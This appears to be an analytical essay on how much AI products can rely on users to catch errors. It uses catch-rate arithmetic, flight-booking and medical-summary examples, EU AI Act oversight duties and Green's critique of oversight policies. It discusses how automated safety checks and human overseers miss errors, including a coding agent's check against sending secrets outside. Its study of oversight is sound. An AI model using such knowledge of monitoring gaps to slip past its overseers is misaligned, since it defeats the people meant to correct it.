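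Errors that both the software and its users tend to miss are a *shared blind spot*. They matter most when each check looks good on its own. Suppose each catches 90% of errors. If their misses are independent, only 1% of errors get past both. If they miss exactly the same errors, 10% get past both, and the second check adds nothing. A company that multiplies the two miss rates could therefore underestimate the remaining errors tenfold.

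A person and a classifier can both miss the danger in a command that looks routine. The user is more likely to catch what the software missed if they have information it lacks, such as that a folder named "old" holds the only copy of their thesis. Asking the user whether they still need that folder makes better use of that information than asking them to approve a line of code.

The small gain also takes users' time. At the testers' rate, users would have to see about 176 dangerous commands for each extra one they stopped. If one command in 1,000 were dangerous, they would have to review roughly 176,000 commands, or about 240 hours of work at five seconds each. That much review might be worthwhile to save a hospital's database, but not to save a folder with a backup.

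Six catches are too few to estimate *u* precisely. Its Wilson interval runs from about 2% to 11%, which means the testers added between 0.3 and 1.2 points. These figures also don't transfer to other tasks. The check targets destructive or irreversible actions, so it had an advantage here that it wouldn't have in judging whether a hotel suits a family. An evaluator therefore has to measure *u* for each product by planting errors that the automated check is known to miss.

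### Five conditions for relying on the user

Five conditions determine whether a company can leave an error to the user:

1. The user can notice the error from what the product shows them.
2. They know what the right output would be.
3. They have time to act before the harm occurs.
4. Correcting the error takes little effort, and the control works.
5. They can undo most of the harm if they miss the error at first.

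The first four conditions affect how many errors users catch, and the fifth affects how much a missed error matters. Thermostat users often meet all five when a room gets too warm, but they fail the first when a fault only wastes energy.

These conditions overlap with those in recent research. Gaube and colleagues say that error detection depends on how detectable the errors are, how capable the overseer is and how well the available interventions work. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) proposes four requirements for the overseer, which Faas, Kerstan and colleagues summarise in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025). The overseer needs the means to intervene (*causal power*), enough knowledge to recognise a risk (*epistemic access*), control over their own conduct, which fatigue can weaken (*self-control*), and the motivation to do the job properly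 (*fitting intentions*).

Consumers often fall short on the last two because supervising isn't their goal. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) point out in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that someone using an AI agent has to pursue their own goal while judging whether each of the agent's steps is accurate and safe.

Users can miss many errors even if they do fairly well at each step of correcting them. If they notice 80% of errors, know the right answer for 90% of those, have time to act on 90% of the remainder, and make the effort to correct 80% of what is left, they correct only 52% of all errors.

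Asking users to check everything is a poor way to raise that figure. Faas and colleagues gave psychologists and computer scientists 20 minutes to oversee an AI system's grading of 82 exam answers, or about 15 seconds per answer. Many participants tried to check the answers one by one, which they found ineffective and frustrating. They felt better about concentrating on borderline grades or on the AI's known weaknesses. The workshops explored how people experienced the task, so they are better evidence about motivation than about accuracy, but overseers who find the work pointless are unlikely to keep doing it carefully.

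### Booking a trip and summarising a doctor's letter

Two hypothetical products show why a company should apply the conditions to each kind of error rather than to a product as a whole. One is an AI assistant that chooses and books flights, and the other turns a hospital discharge letter into a short summary for the patient.

| Error | Can the user notice it? | Do they know what is right? | Can they correct it in time? | Can they undo the harm? |
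|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flight on the wrong date | Yes, if the date appears before payment | Yes | Yes | Usually, at a price |
| Connection too short to clear passport control | Perhaps | Often not | Yes, before payment | Not once they miss the flight |
| Better flight left out of the results | No | No | Only if they search again | Partly, if they can cancel |
| Summary gives the wrong day for a check-up | Only by comparing it with the letter | Only if they remember | Usually | Usually, by rebooking |
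| Summary gives ten times the right dose | Perhaps, from the label on the medicine | Often not | Yes, before the first dose | Not always |
| Summary omits a warning to seek help for a fever | No | No | No | Not always |

The travel company can reasonably rely on customers to catch a wrong date if it shows the day of the week and the full date just before payment. It shouldn't rely on them to catch a connection that's too short, because many travellers don't know how long passport control takes. Software can compare the connection with the airport's recommended minimum and show a specific warning before booking a shorter one.

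The medical summary is much harder to supervise. Most patients want a summary because they find the letter hard to understand, so they are poorly placed to judge whether the summary is accurate. Mitchell and colleagues cite studies in which users of generative AI took a fluent style or citations as evidence of accuracy, and patients may do the same. A well-written summary with a link after every sentence could therefore make a wrong dose more convincing.

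*Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing* (2026), which is mainly about policing, argues that meaningfully verifying general-purpose AI means repeating the work the system was supposed to do. This applies to the missing fever warning, which a patient could discover only by reading the whole letter. It is too strong for the flight, since checking a date takes much less time than finding a ticket.

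The hospital needs safeguards that don't depend on the patient. The software could copy doses from the prescription record instead of rewriting them, and include every warning on a doctor-approved list. A pharmacist could review summaries for patients on high-risk medicines. Showing the original sentence beside each line of the summary would help patients spot a changed dose, but not an omission.

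### What Article 14 requires

European law relies on human oversight but doesn't set a minimum share of errors that people must catch. Article 14 of the AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. In the European Commission's text, the oversight measures must suit the system's risks, autonomy and context of use. Overseers must also be able to stop the system safely.

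The article also requires providers to enable overseers to "remain aware" of *automation bias*, which it describes as a tendency to rely automatically, or too much, on a system's output. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, see a considerable risk that providers will treat this requirement as a duty to display a notice. They argue that the law should instead require measures that make the bias less likely.

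Responsibility is also divided awkwardly. Automation bias depends partly on the interface, which the provider controls, and partly on workload and training, which the *deployer* (the organisation using the system) controls. Under Article 26, in the European Commission's text, the deployer must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, and must keep any automatic logs under its control for at least six months. But only the provider must make overseers aware of automation bias.

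Laux and Ruschemeier doubt that regulators could easily prove a breach, because one bad decision doesn't establish a bias and many decisions have no agreed right answer. Planted errors could help establish a bias, but regulators would also need to know how often staff override correct outputs. The article covers trusting a system too much but not trusting it too little, so a provider might encourage staff to reject outputs more readily. Staff would then catch more errors, but could harm people by overturning correct decisions about them.

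Most of the consumer products discussed so far fall outside these duties. High-risk systems include those in listed areas such as education, asylum and criminal proceedings, and some AI in products that must already meet EU safety law. A travel assistant probably isn't high-risk, but a medical summary tool might be if it counts as a medical device. Article 3's definition of a deployer also excludes people who use AI for personal, non-professional purposes. A patient at home therefore has no legal duty to supervise the summary, although the provider of a high-risk tool still has duties.

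None of the high-risk rules apply yet. They will apply from 2 December 2027 in the listed areas and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products, according to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*. The original dates were 16 months earlier for the listed areas (Orrick, *EU AI Act Update*, 2026) and a year earlier for regulated products (FPF, *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline*, 2026). A European standard on transparency and human oversight was still a draft in March 2026, when Serbia's standards body, ISS (2026), approved a project to adopt it.

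### Green's case against oversight rules

Some critics think requiring human oversight can do more harm than good. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2021) surveyed 41 laws, proposals and guidance documents. Twenty restrict "solely" automated decisions, 14 emphasise human discretion, and seven require human involvement to be "meaningful".

The first of the argument's two steps is that most of the evidence suggests people can't do what these policies require of them. Police in London, for example, judged facial recognition matches correct three times as often as they actually were. American judges often override algorithms that predict defendants' behaviour, but typically in harmful ways, such as detaining people whom the algorithm recommended for release.

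Second, if oversight doesn't work, requiring it gives false reassurance. An agency can adopt a flawed algorithm because a person will check it, and then blame that person when something goes wrong. After Detroit police wrongly arrested a man because of a false facial recognition match, the police chief said "it wasn't facial recognition that failed" and blamed the investigation, though he had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time.

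Green also doubts that oversight should be judged by the number of overrides. British and European data protection authorities warn in their guidance that decisions should count as solely automated if people agree with an algorithm too often. But a careful overseer of a reliable system should nearly always agree with it, and staff could satisfy the guidance by overriding good decisions at random. Green argues that an algorithm that needs frequent overrides should be improved or withdrawn.

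Later work makes similar complaints. *Humanwashing* (2026) criticises developers for using a "human in the loop" as reassurance, and *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) uses the term "fictional human oversight" for arrangements that weaken human control while keeping its appearance. Mitchell and colleagues object that AI companies tell users to double-check outputs but give them almost no effective way to do so.

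The first step of Green's argument has better support than the second. The survey shows that policymakers assume oversight works, and the examples show officials using it to deflect criticism. Neither shows how many agencies would have rejected a flawed algorithm if the law hadn't offered oversight as a solution. The evidence also comes largely from predictions about crime and risk, where the overseer can't see the right answer. A traveller checking a date can much more easily tell whether it is right. Green acknowledges one encouraging case, in which child welfare staff in Pennsylvania overrode many of an algorithm's errors, and *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* describes the research as mixed.

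### What users provide besides error-catching

One reply to Green is that people have reasons besides correcting errors to keep a human involved. *Humans in the Loop* (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, 2023) distinguishes nine roles for that human, including correcting errors, taking over in an emergency, giving reasons for a decision, protecting the dignity of the person it affects, and being accountable for it.

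In consumer products, users also supply preferences. If an assistant proposes a 6 a.m. flight and the traveller rejects it, there may have been no error to catch. Only the traveller knows how much an extra two hours of sleep is worth to them. A catch rate doesn't measure this contribution, so a low rate is no reason to stop letting users choose.

Users' right to refuse automation doesn't depend on how many of its errors they catch. People may want to turn off a personalised feed or drive their own car even if the automation would make fewer mistakes than they would. A household that overrides a demand response event may raise the cost of electricity slightly, but the utility promised its customers that they could override.

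Accountability is a weaker reply, because holding someone accountable is fair only if they had the power and information to prevent the harm. After two Boeing 737 Max crashes killed 346 people in 2018 and 2019, Boeing initially blamed the pilots. Investigators then found a design flaw in the automated flight control system and training materials that didn't adequately describe it. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (2025) argues that human oversight often fails for reasons outside the overseer's control, and that the law should avoid scapegoating overseers.

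These replies justify keeping the override button, but not counting it as protection against errors. A company can defend an approval step because it respects the customer's wishes, or because tests show that it stops mistakes. If the company has evidence only that the step respects the customer's wishes, it shouldn't remove other safeguards on the assumption that the step also stops mistakes.

Green proposes instead that institutions prove oversight works before they use an algorithm. An agency would test how people work with the algorithm, first with members of the public and then with professionals, and publish a justification for public approval. A full public review would be excessive for a thermostat, but it makes sense to require the same proof from any developer who cites users as a safeguard.

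### Which errors to leave to the user

The decision depends on how much harm would remain after both the software and the user had done their part:

remaining harm = number of errors × (1 − *a*) × (1 − *u*) × harm per missed error

Suppose a travel assistant with no automated date check makes a million bookings a year, and 5,000 have the wrong date. If users catch 90% of the errors, 500 people will have to change a ticket. Suppose also that a medical assistant produces a million summaries, 100 of which contain a dangerous dose, and patients catch half of these errors. Its error rate is fifty times lower, but 50 patients are still at risk of serious injury. The travel company can compensate its customers, but the medical company needs a safeguard beyond patients' own checking.

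| Kind of error | Who should catch it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| None: the choice is a matter of preference | The user decides | An early or a late flight |
| Users catch most errors, and misses are easy to undo | The user | Wrong date on a refundable ticket |
| Users catch some errors, and misses are costly | The user, plus a check with different information | A connection that is too short |
| Users catch few errors, or the harm is permanent | A safeguard that works if the user does nothing | A dangerous dose in a summary |

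For the last row, the developer should ask whether the product would still be acceptable if users caught nothing. If it wouldn't, the developer can limit what the system can do, delay the action so someone can cancel it, or assign the check to a trained person. Claude Code's automated check, for example, is designed never to waive the rules against sending code or passwords to outside destinations. Users who want to send them anyway have to run the command themselves or leave the automatic mode.

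A developer also has to watch for problems that no single user can see. Gaube and colleagues distinguish *real-time oversight* of single outputs from *systemic oversight*, in which developers or other staff look for patterns across many cases and change the system. If a travel assistant confuses the day and the month in one booking out of 500, each affected customer sees an isolated mistake, but the company can find the pattern across thousands of bookings and correct the software rather than rely on the next customer to notice the error.

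Training and design may make users better overseers, but a company should test whether they do. Mitchell and colleagues recommend adding pauses at important decisions, rotating overseers to protect their attention, and having people practise the skills they need to judge the work. Their position paper draws on earlier research, so it doesn't establish how many more errors users of a particular product would catch. Rotation makes more sense for a company's staff than for someone booking a holiday alone.

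A developer who claims that users provide effective oversight should publish:

1. How often the system makes each kind of error, how serious the errors are, and who decided what counted as one.
2. The catch rate and false override rate for each kind, with the number of planted errors and the margins of error. The results should cover ordinary users, including late in long sessions and after months of use.
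3. A four-cell table showing which errors the automated check and the users caught together, separately or not at all.
4. The share of actions that users had a real chance to stop, counting those that ran without a prompt or finished before anyone could react.
5. What happened after errors that nobody caught, including how many users managed to undo the damage and how long it took.

The developer should also release enough of the planted errors for outsiders to judge how hard they were to spot. Users who appear careless help a company sell automated checking, and a company that wants to avoid paying for other safeguards benefits if users appear vigilant. Until outsiders can examine such evidence, a buyer or regulator should set *u* to zero and judge the product by the errors its other safeguards would let through.
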